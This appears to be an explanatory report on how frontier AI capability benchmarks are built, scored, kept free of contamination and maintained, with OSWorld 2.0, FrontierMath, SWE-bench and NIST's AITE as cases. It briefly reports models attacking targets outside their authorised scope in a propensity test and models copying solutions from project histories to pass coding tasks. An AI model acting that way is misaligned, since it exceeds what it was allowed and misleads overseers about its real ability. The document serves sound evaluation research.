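# Standardised evaluations of frontier AI capabilities and the funding of independent researchers to build them

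## What standardised capability evaluations are and why they became a research aim

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, grades its output and reports a score. A standardised evaluation fixes the tasks, test conditions and scoring in advance and applies them to every model, so that a difference between two scores reflects a difference between the models. Most standardised evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They matter most for frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time, because developers and governments use the results to judge how dangerous or useful a new model is.

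### The parts of an evaluation

In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to decide first why they are running a test, for example to compare models or to judge the risk of misuse. That purpose shapes every later decision. Next they should define the "construct", the specific ability they want to measure, which limits what anyone can claim from the score.

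OSWorld 2.0 is a benchmark for computer-use agents, which are models that operate a desktop computer by reading the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes and commands. It is meant to measure their ability to finish long pieces of office, creative and technical work. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It must read a PDF guide, find the right amount among messy receipts, match it to bank records, and revise the claim when a new email arrives halfway through.

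The harness is the software that runs the model during the test. The OSWorld 2.0 harness sends the model screenshots, carries out the actions it chooses, waits three seconds after each one and stops after 500 steps. Evaluators also have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on its highest reasoning setting, completed 18.5% of the tasks when it could take one action per step and 20.6% when it could send several at once.

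The scoring rule turns the machine's state at the end of a run into a number. OSWorld 2.0 tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. Programs verify most of them, and another AI model judges the rest, which carry 11.5% of the total score. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, defines the two resulting scores. Binary accuracy is the percentage of tasks on which every checkpoint passes. The partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints that an agent satisfies per task. An agent that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would get a partial score of 96% and a binary accuracy of zero.

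Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, describe the reported score as the output of a pipeline. Each stage can distort it. They re-examined 150 runs that five computer-use benchmarks, including the first OSWorld, had marked as failures. Two AI judges labelled every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them. Of the failure verdicts, 15.3% were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected the result. In 4.7%, the task itself was broken; one, for example, asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The error rate ranged from zero in 24 runs on one benchmark to more than a fifth on two others. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it gives no estimate of how many passes were undeserved.

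### What a capability evaluation leaves out

Evaluators also test what a model tends to do (its "propensity"), how well its safeguards hold, and whether the company behind it follows sound safety practices. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes several kinds of cybersecurity results. With its production safeguards switched off, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a capability evaluation that measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. To test propensity, OpenAI gave the model a difficult or impossible hacking task and checked whether it would attack targets outside its authorised scope. Astra did so in 0% of cases and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 48%. The version of Astra released to the public refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, and a safeguard evaluation would measure how reliably it keeps refusing when users try to get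 round the block. An audit of the company would examine OpenAI's procedures.

A good result on one of these tests can't substitute for a good result on another. A model may be able to do something that it rarely does, and a safeguard may hide an ability without removing it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, therefore places tests of maximum capability before the developer adds safeguards and tests of the safeguards afterwards.

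Outside evaluators often have to test the finished product, where the two can be confused. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Anthropic's classifiers screened every prompt to Claude Fable 5 for questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering. When a classifier flagged a prompt, the system either refused it or passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code, a harness that some evaluators used, recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer. An evaluator who missed the log would have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

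Uplift studies are also separate. They measure what an AI model adds to human performance by comparing people who have access to the model with people who have, for example, only web search. A model's own benchmark score isn't enough to determine this.

### Two scores that look comparable

Two models' scores are comparable only if the models face the same tasks, under the same conditions, with the same scoring. The International Network says that scoring criteria and graders should always match, but it allows conditions to vary more, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do with a better one. Conditions can change scores greatly, however. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scores 62.7% or 99.9% on the same benchmark, depending on the harness.

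Results on OSWorld 2.0 show how comparisons go wrong when all of these vary at once. "OSWorld 2.0" reported a best score of 20.6%, for Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI later reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. A reader comparing the two scores could conclude that Astra is three and a half times as good at using a computer.

| | Claude Opus 4.8: 20.6% | GPT-6 Astra: 72.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Only fully completed tasks count | Partial credit for checkpoints |
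| Tasks | All 108, release 2026.06.24 | Subset that works without internet access, release 2026.08.08 |
| Conditions | Highest reasoning setting, several actions per step, 500 steps | Best result at any reasoning setting |
| Who reported it | The benchmark's authors | The model's developer |

Most of the gap comes from the scoring. The same runs that gave Opus 4.8 its 20.6% also gave it a partial-credit score of 54.8%. Using partial credit for both models reduces the gap between the headline figures from 52 points to 18. Even those 18 points don't show that one model is better, because the two were run on different tests. Steel.dev, which runs a leaderboard for agents, warns that the June and August releases differ in both tasks and grading.

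OpenAI's table doesn't report the share of tasks that Astra completed in full, but other agents' scores allow a rough estimate. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark, lists one run of Claude Opus 5 on its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard with a partial score of 73.1% and a binary score of 33.3%. Steel.dev lists an agent from Simular at 73.0% and 28.3%. Astra's binary score is probably closer to a third than to three quarters, but this is a guess because the task sets differ.

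Claude Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, is a much better comparison for Astra. The same row of OpenAI's table lists its score as 70.2% on the same offline subset with partial credit, from a run by the benchmark's creators. Astra leads it by 2.4 points.

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. In XLANG Lab's results, with several actions allowed per step, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on partial credit (49.5% to 48.9%) but lower on completed tasks (13.0% to 18.2%). The same model can also have different scores on the same benchmark. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 twice with the same reasoning setting and the same way of batching actions, once at 44.3% of tasks completed and once at 31.4%, without explaining the difference.

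### A standardised test and a standard for testing

OSWorld 2.0, run on a stated release with stated settings, is a standardised test, which anyone can apply to many models. A standard for testing is a set of rules that many different tests can follow, such as the one the US standards agency NIST is drafting. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft guide of January 2026 that covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results, but contains no test questions.

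The two are easy to confuse because people call both of them "standards", but each can exist without the other. Two laboratories could follow the NIST guide exactly, use different benchmarks, and publish careful results that nobody could rank against each other. The OSWorld case shows that disclosure alone doesn't make results comparable. OpenAI labelled its row with the release, the subset and the scoring rule, as a good reporting standard would require. A careful reader could see that 72.6% and 20.6% shouldn't be compared directly, but no reader could convert one into the other.

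### Who needs comparable results

Developers need standardised evaluations to set and apply safety thresholds, the levels of capability at which they commit to stronger protections. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework, so it strengthened its protections against misuse. Such a threshold only works if the tests measure the same thing from one model to the next. Developers also need to know the upper limit of what a model can do, since a test with weak elicitation could place a dangerous model below the threshold.

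Governments have to decide what to demand of developers and how to adopt AI themselves. NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the heads of six companies signed a voluntary White House document in September 2026, promising to monitor their systems' capabilities and work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with the companies or what their reports include. If each company's evaluator uses its own method, officials will not be able to tell from the reports whose model deserves the most concern.

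Buyers have more practical concerns, and NIST's intended readers include procurement specialists. A firm that wants finished expense claims should look at completed tasks, because someone has to find and fix the errors in a claim that is 90% right. It should also compare prices. In XLANG Lab's tests, Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task and GPT-5.5 about $25.

Researchers who track progress need scores that mean the same thing from one year to the next, but they haven't settled on which score to use. Epoch AI charts the share of OSWorld 2.0 tasks completed in full and keeps the partial scores in its data files. Steel.dev ranks by partial score, arguing that it separates the systems better. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who took one point from each chart would repeat the mistake of comparing the 20.6% with the 72.6%.

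### How the aim arose, and its two halves

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. In their joint launch statement, they said the Forum's first objective was to advance safety research that would, among other things, "enable independent, standardized evaluations of capabilities and safety" (Anthropic, 2023). They planned to start with a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks. Three months later, the Forum and philanthropic partners announced the AI Safety Fund, which would pay outside researchers to develop evaluations.

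It made sense to list standardised evaluations under research because agreed methods didn't exist. The Frontier Model Forum later wrote in its taxonomy that evaluations of frontier models differed substantially in methods, purpose and terminology. Two and a half years after the launch, NIST still described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The Forum keeps the 2023 phrase word for word among its objectives.

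Standardisation makes scores comparable. It is a separate requirement from independence, which deals with the interests of whoever runs the test and chooses which results to publish. A developer can run a standardised evaluation that is not independent by testing its own model on a fixed public benchmark under the official settings. The score may be accurate, but the developer still decides which benchmarks and which of several scoring rules appear in the announcement.

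SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, examined Astra before its release. According to NPR, OpenAI had agreed to five business days, but SecureBio received four and cut the scope of its assessment. Independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions under which outside evaluators work. Although SecureBio was an outside evaluator, the results of its shortened test can't be compared directly with those of a full-length test of another model.

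Some programmes aim for both. NIST has launched one called AITE, which tests models on previously unseen data, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. It will begin with large vision-language models, which take in images as well as text.

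## Building the test tasks and keeping them sound

If the tasks in an evaluation measure the wrong ability, or their answer keys are wrong, fixed test conditions only make the mistake repeatable. The chemistry benchmark DualChem shows how test tasks are built. Scale AI, a company that builds testing infrastructure, released it in October 2026 with CAISSI, the centre at NIST that tests advanced AI and began as the US AI Safety Institute. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that DualChem has 600 questions and that Scale has tested about 30 frontier models on them. The models typically answer about 50% correctly, and the best reach about 67%.

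### Stating the capability and the decision

After choosing an ability to measure, a test builder still has to say who will use the score and what they will use it to decide. This step is easy to skip. The government chose chemistry when Scale asked where in national security to begin. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, told FedScoop that her team wanted to study how models handle "dual-use" questions, whose answers could be used for good or harm, and how much a model could help a novice. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, called the benchmark another tool for assessing AI risk.

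Neither of them named a decision that depends on the score. An official who learns that a model answers 67% of the questions correctly can't tell from that score whether to ask for stronger safeguards. With a rule such as "any model above this score goes through a trial with human novices before release", officials could act on the score. The test's builder would also know how hard to make the questions, since a test is most useful when it separates models near the threshold.

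DualChem also covers propensity and safeguards. Scale found large differences between models' and experts' ratings of how dangerous questions were. Even when models identified a question as potentially dual-use, they usually answered it. Sehwag had expected them to refuse more often where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, a model that is good at chemistry but often refuses may get a lower accuracy score than a weaker model that refuses less. To measure capability, builders should count refusals separately or test a version of the model without safeguards.

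### Choosing the type of task

Questions are the cheapest type of test task. Experts can write hundreds of them across a whole field, and an evaluator can give the same set to dozens of models. The answers show what a model knows and what it can work out from the information in a prompt.

Tests made up of separate questions don't show whether a model can finish a piece of work. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduces MedChemBench, a set of 99 problems in medicinal chemistry. In most of them, the model sees what researchers knew at some point in a real project and has to explain results, compare compounds or predict their properties. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit. Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the test doesn't establish whether a model can discover a drug,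 because each answer was a single attempt without tools, feedback or new experiments.

A single average can also hide a low score on the tasks that matter most. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.3% on MedChemBench overall. According to Infobae, it earned 95.4% of the credit for reconstructing molecular structures but only about half for selecting compounds and predicting numerical properties. Those last two tasks would matter more to a drug company.

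Agent tasks come closer to real work because the model has to use software and act on the results. *Crucible* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) contains 1,078 such tasks, built from 18 published datasets, that cover four stages of chemical research: designing a molecule, making it, testing it and analysing the data. Stronger models gained more from access to tools, so a question set without tools may understate the gap between strong and weak models. The laboratory tasks, however, use robotic simulators or measurements that chemists had already made, so a good score is little evidence that a model could handle spilled reagents or a reaction that fails for no obvious reason.

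An uplift study measures how much a person gains from a model's help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems that they could solve at a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help available. Scoring the models on questions alone would not have revealed this gap. But trials with people are slow, and nobody is likely to repeat one for each of 30 models.

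Scale built DualChem as a set of questions, which limits what its results can show about Sehwag's second aim. No novices take part, so the test measures the help a model could offer but not uplift itself. It also doesn't test whether someone could obtain the materials, carry out the procedure and notice when a step had gone wrong. Scale excluded openly harmful requests because it considered that existing benchmarks already covered them. DualChem is probably most useful as a screen. If a model fails most of the questions under good elicitation, it is unlikely to help a novice much, while a high score is a reason to pay for the slower study with novices.

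### Writing and reviewing the items

Builders either commission items (the individual questions or tasks) from experts or take them from existing material. Epoch AI commissioned the problems for FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics. More than 60 mathematicians wrote new, unpublished problems for it (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). A computer has to be able to check each answer, and the chance of guessing it must be below 1%, so most answers are large numbers or complex mathematical objects. Other mathematicians then reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty.

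SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, harvests its tasks from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code changes that resolved them. The model receives the report or request and the old code, and passes if its solution satisfies tests it can't see. Harvesting is inexpensive and provides real problems, but the projects' programmers wrote those tests to check one particular change and had no reason to make them accept every other correct solution.

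DualChem is one of the commissioned sets. Experts curated its questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Commissioning takes a lot of work, even for a small set. One of the creators of ChemBench, an earlier chemistry benchmark, recalls in *Behind the ChemBench Paper* that everyone in a new research group had to write and review questions daily.

The format of the answer affects what a reviewer has to check. Scale AI's *SciPredict*, which tests whether models can predict the results of experiments, uses three formats. Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but a model can get them right by luck. Free-form questions give the model fewer clues, but another model has to judge the answers against criteria that experts wrote. For numerical predictions, experts set a range of acceptable values, so the score depends partly on how wide that range is.

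### Measuring people on the same tasks

A score of 67% would be impressive if professional chemists scored 60% on the same questions, but not if they scored 95%. Scale compared models with experts on how dangerous the questions were, but FedScoop reports no accuracy score for human chemists. The result therefore shows how the models compare with one another, not with trained chemists.

The ChemBench researchers collected human answers. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* reports that language models outperformed chemists in every topic area. The researchers also found that the models couldn't reliably apply chemical reasoning or judge how well they had done. A human baseline makes scores easier to interpret, but the questions still don't test whether a model can do a chemist's job.

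The conditions for the human participants matter as much as those for the models. Four of the benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used had scores from experts who worked with internet access only. Novices with language models beat those experts on three of the four, but they might not beat experts who also had language models. A builder should record what tools and how much time participants had. For a dangerous capability, the builder should test novices as well as specialists, because results from the two groups help answer different questions about risk.

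### Contamination and what to keep hidden

Once test items are public, they or close copies can end up in the training data of the models they are meant to test. This contamination can raise a score without any change in ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a case. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that OpenAI selected in 2024. OpenAI became suspicious when its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't explicitly ask for, yet GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which software release had introduced it.

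OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, each from a different developer, about every problem in the set, with 15 turns to try different approaches. One judge model rated how much specific information the three models revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem word for word. The experiment showed that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores.

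One way to avoid testing models on material they saw in training is to use recent papers. SciPredict uses only papers that first appeared online after 31 March 2025. This works only for models whose training data ended before then, so the protection weakens with each new generation. OpenAI built MedChemBench from 117 published papers and patents, and Infobae notes that the company can't rule out that its models had already seen them.

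Another option is to give the funder only part of the test set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had access to 28 of the 48 non-public problems in the benchmark's hardest tier, while Epoch withheld the other 20. If an OpenAI model did much better on the 28 than on the 20, Epoch would have reason to suspect contamination. With so few problems, a small difference would be weak evidence.

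Scale and CAISSI held back the DualChem data. Fenkell argued that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so a government needs questions that no model has seen. Sequestering data offers the strongest protection, but a secret problem can still have a public shortcut. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 seems to have solved one problem using a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

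### NIST's sequestered tests

NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026 to offer sequestered testing as a service. The *AITE Overview* describes two ways to take part. A data provider supplies a meaningful task and a dataset that nobody else can access. A model provider submits a model, which NIST runs on the available tests.

To submit a model, an organisation contacts NIST, signs a participation agreement and follows the evaluation plan. The model has to work with the programme's software interface. NIST tests models in the order in which they arrive, as capacity allows. According to the overview, NIST will post the results of every submitted system next to the name of the organisation behind it. Participation is voluntary, but this policy means a developer can't submit a model and then hide a bad score.

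The test data stays hidden. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* classes both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for material that is sensitive but not secret. What outsiders can see is the design of each test. For the genomics test, NIST (2026) published a specification that describes 10,000 images of DNA sequencing data from difficult regions of the human genome. Each comes with a list of supposed genetic variants, and the model has to say whether the whole list is correct. The reference answers rest on data from several sequencing technologies, which experts confirmed. The score is the average of two error rates:

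C = (P_miss + P_false alarm) / 2

P_miss is the rate at which the model accepts a list that contains an error, and P_false alarm is the rate at which it rejects a correct one. Lower scores are better, and a model that flips a coin should score about 0.5.

The other two initial tasks also combine images with text. In the quantum science test (641 trials), the model receives an image of part of a measurement from a quantum dot device, a tiny structure that traps single electrons, and must give the probabilities that it shows one dot, two or none. In the public safety test (3,000 trials), the model receives three frames from a video and must determine whether they show evidence of an emergency or similar event.

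For now, AITE is mainly a trial of the procedure. None of its tasks involves the risks that worry developers and governments most, such as cyberattacks, weapons or a model acting on its own over many steps. NIST warns against assuming that results on the current tasks will carry over to new ones. In its road map, NIST (2026) hopes for hundreds of tests, with enough security for controlled but unclassified data. That would still exclude classified material, which some tests of weapons knowledge may need.

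### The cost of secrecy

Outsiders can't check test items that are hidden. NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives scores for one unnamed example model. On the genomics test, the model's average error rate was 0.5606 (95% confidence interval 0.5492 to 0.5721), which is worse than flipping a coin. The model may consistently misread the images, or the prompts or reference answers may be faulty. Outsiders can't investigate because only NIST has the images.

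DualChem has the same weakness. If some of its answer keys are wrong, the best model's real accuracy may differ from 67%, and no outside chemist can check. An outsider did find apparent faults in another Scale benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Anyone could read its 731 public tasks, so a programmer was able to audit all of them alone. The programmer judged 15% to 24% of them unsolvable and reported this to the maintainers, but got no reply, according to the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*.

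A builder can recover some of this scrutiny without publishing the whole test. Epoch has published 12 of its FrontierMath problems so that people can see what the rest are like. A builder could also let outside experts inspect a random sample under a confidentiality agreement, then publish the error rate they find. Retired questions can be released in full. In dual-use chemistry, even retired questions may be too dangerous to publish, so confidential inspection matters more.

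### How errors survive expert review

Three audits in 2026 found far more errors in benchmarks than their users had reason to expect. All three benchmarks had already been through some form of quality control.

OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified to remove bad items. In 2024 three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the company kept 500. For the 2026 audit, OpenAI selected 138 of the 500 that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that the description never mentioned, such as the exact name of a new function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for. For example, one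 task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three.

The 59.4% figure applies to 138 problems that a strong model had trouble with, and the rate across all 500 is probably lower. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. If a model without inside knowledge failed all of them, it could score at most 83.6%. The record at the time of the audit was 80.9%, only 2.7 points below that limit, which left developers little room to improve.

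OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, and other organisations were also moving to it. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, announced that it would track the benchmark on its public dashboard because the benchmark gave a clearer signal.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited this set too. By then, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the surrounding code for each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement, which left 200 tasks classed as broken, or 27.4% of the set. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and arrived at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of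 the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since nobody examined the tasks that the filter had passed.

A broken task can also make a model look better than it is. The best model scored 80.3%, which means it passed about 587 tasks. The agents counted only 531 sound tasks and the engineers 482, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones, and perhaps more than 100. Some tests were too weak and let incomplete solutions through. Cheating may be another reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

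The errors in FrontierMath are more surprising because specialists wrote every problem for the benchmark. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues had a random sample reviewed a second time and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. After a human review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, then released the remaining 338 as a second version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of original problems with errors at 42%.

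The set had grown since 2024, so the two error rates don't describe exactly the same problems. Even so, the first estimate was almost certainly much too low, probably because each problem takes a specialist hours or days and few reviewers will redo that much work to check someone else's answer. Rechecking the whole set became practical once models could solve the problems. OpenAI similarly says that agents can now inspect coding tests and failed attempts in a depth that used to be impractical. Human experts still had to confirm the findings in both cases.

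Who does the checking also matters. Epoch, to its credit, examined its own benchmark and published the result. OpenAI audited tests on which its products compete, and it had an interest in showing that faulty tasks caused some of its models' failures. It explained what was wrong with individual tasks, which makes its findings easier to check, and the independent audit of SWE-bench Pro also found faulty tasks, though its figure was somewhat lower.

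### Saturation

Even a benchmark without errors stops being useful at saturation, when the best models score too high for the test to distinguish them. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, reached saturation in about 14 months. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later solved 6 of the 48 non-public problems, or 13%. GPT-5.4 reached 38%, although that figure counts every problem it solved at least once in ten attempts. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that remain private in the second version.

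The first and last figures come from different versions of the test. In June Epoch had corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the old set. Some of the rise therefore came from repairing the test, but most of it must be real progress, because 5% and 13% are far below even 62%. Epoch also ran a selection of earlier models on the new version. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's posts, notes that all the scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar.

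Parts of a benchmark can saturate before the whole does. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, applied item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. Many of the tasks were no longer informative, but a group of hard ones still separated the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks. A builder could drop the easy items and keep the rest, but the audit of SWE-bench Verified suggests caution, because the items that strong models keep failing are also the most likely to be broken. The remaining failures therefore need more checking by hand as scores approach the ceiling.

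Epoch's next test avoids some of these problems by using questions that nobody has answered. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The test has no answer key that could leak or contain errors, so the problems can be public. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 (3%).

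This approach has its own weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* says that AI translated 18 of the conjectures into Lean and that the translations may contain errors, so a model could prove something slightly different from the real conjecture. A test on which the leading model solves two problems also gives little information about weaker models. Once someone publishes a proof, that problem is open to contamination like any other public test item.

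### Paying for upkeep

Builders should plan for corrections before the first release. Each version needs a number and a list of changes, and every score should be published with its version number. It also helps to store the models' answers. In January 2026 Epoch found problems with two Tier 4 items. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that one was a fault in the grading program, so Epoch could regrade the old answers without running the models again. When an item itself changes, the models have to be rerun on it, and some older models may no longer be available.

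Checking test problems takes thousands of reviews. Reviewing each of the 1,699 original SWE-bench problems three times took about 5,100 reviews. The later audits of the Verified and Pro sets required at least 828 and 1,430 more, respectively, not counting any rechecks of disagreements. OpenAI no longer recommends either benchmark. Replacement tests also cost money to run. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed each model $300 per problem, so a full run of the Erdős set can cost up to $20,400 for one model.

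A builder therefore needs money for repairs, new items and retesting, and a grant that ends when the benchmark comes out pays for none of that work. The builder also has to decide in advance when to retire the set. Volunteers can report faults in public benchmarks, but DualChem's questions are not public, so finding faults in them falls to Scale, CAISSI and anyone else they allow to see them.

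## Fixing the conditions under which every model is tested

Once the tasks are sound, the evaluator has to settle how every model will attempt them, and publish those conditions with the scores.

### The settings that change a score

A score applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Developers keep updating models after release, so a system may behave differently six months after a test, according to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026). A score also depends on the version of any model that grades the answers. The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other groups warn in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that an evaluation can break when a developer withdraws the grading model. Evaluators should record the exact versions of the tested model and the grading model.

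Evaluators should also report whether the developer's safeguards were on, because refusals can lower the score. An outside evaluator usually needs the developer's help to turn the safeguards off.

Tools can do work that a model would otherwise have to do by reasoning alone. ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run code in a sandbox while it played the puzzle games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and warns that its human testers had no code interpreter.

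For FrontierMath Erdős, the set of 68 unsolved problems, Adamczewski and Bloom let models delegate work to subagents and search a library of mathematics papers. Neither feature had improved accuracy in an earlier test on a similar benchmark, but they included both in case future models make better use of them.

Internet access can give a model the answers as well as background knowledge. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* that the US standards agency considers internet access a particularly consequential choice. For example, Epoch AI lists 17 of the 68 Erdős problems that people or AI systems had solved by 29 October 2026, and a model with web access might now find a published proof. The test therefore runs without a network connection, and the library contains only papers dated up to 2022.

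Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. More effort usually raises the score, but Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, described below, are an exception. A budget limits the total work and can be set in tokens (the units of text that a model processes), money or hours.

Several attempts give a model more chances to get lucky. If it solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving the task at least once in k attempts is

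1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds at a task one time in three has a 70% chance of passing if the evaluator counts the best of three attempts, but only a 33% chance if the evaluator allows one.

Even one institute can choose very different settings for two tests of research mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes the launch settings of FrontierMath: Open Problems, a sister benchmark to the Erdős set.

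| Setting | FrontierMath Erdős | FrontierMath: Open Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Command line, text editor, Python, algebra software, Lean proof language | Command line, Python |
| Internet | None; offline library of 476,000 papers | Web search |
| Budget per attempt | $300 and 72 hours | One million output tokens |
| Attempts per problem | One | Four |

Both sets of choices are reasonable, but a model's scores on the two benchmarks would differ for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the problems.

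### One harness for every model, or one for each

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the harness alone can affect a model's score. The model plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. It is scored on how many actions it needs compared with people. On the day Astra launched, ARC Prize reported scores of 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

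The main difference between the two harnesses is memory. Under the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had examined the official harness about a month earlier. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, the working-out before its answer. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. The model could see a list of recent moves but not the plans behind them, so it had to keep working out the game again. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning between requests, and it condenses a long conversation (a method called compaction) instead of cutting off the beginning.

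ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort under both harnesses. The dollar figures are the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
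| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The two headline scores were measured at different effort levels. Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort in the Standard harness and 99.9% at high effort in the Provider Adapter. When both harnesses are run at maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every effort level.

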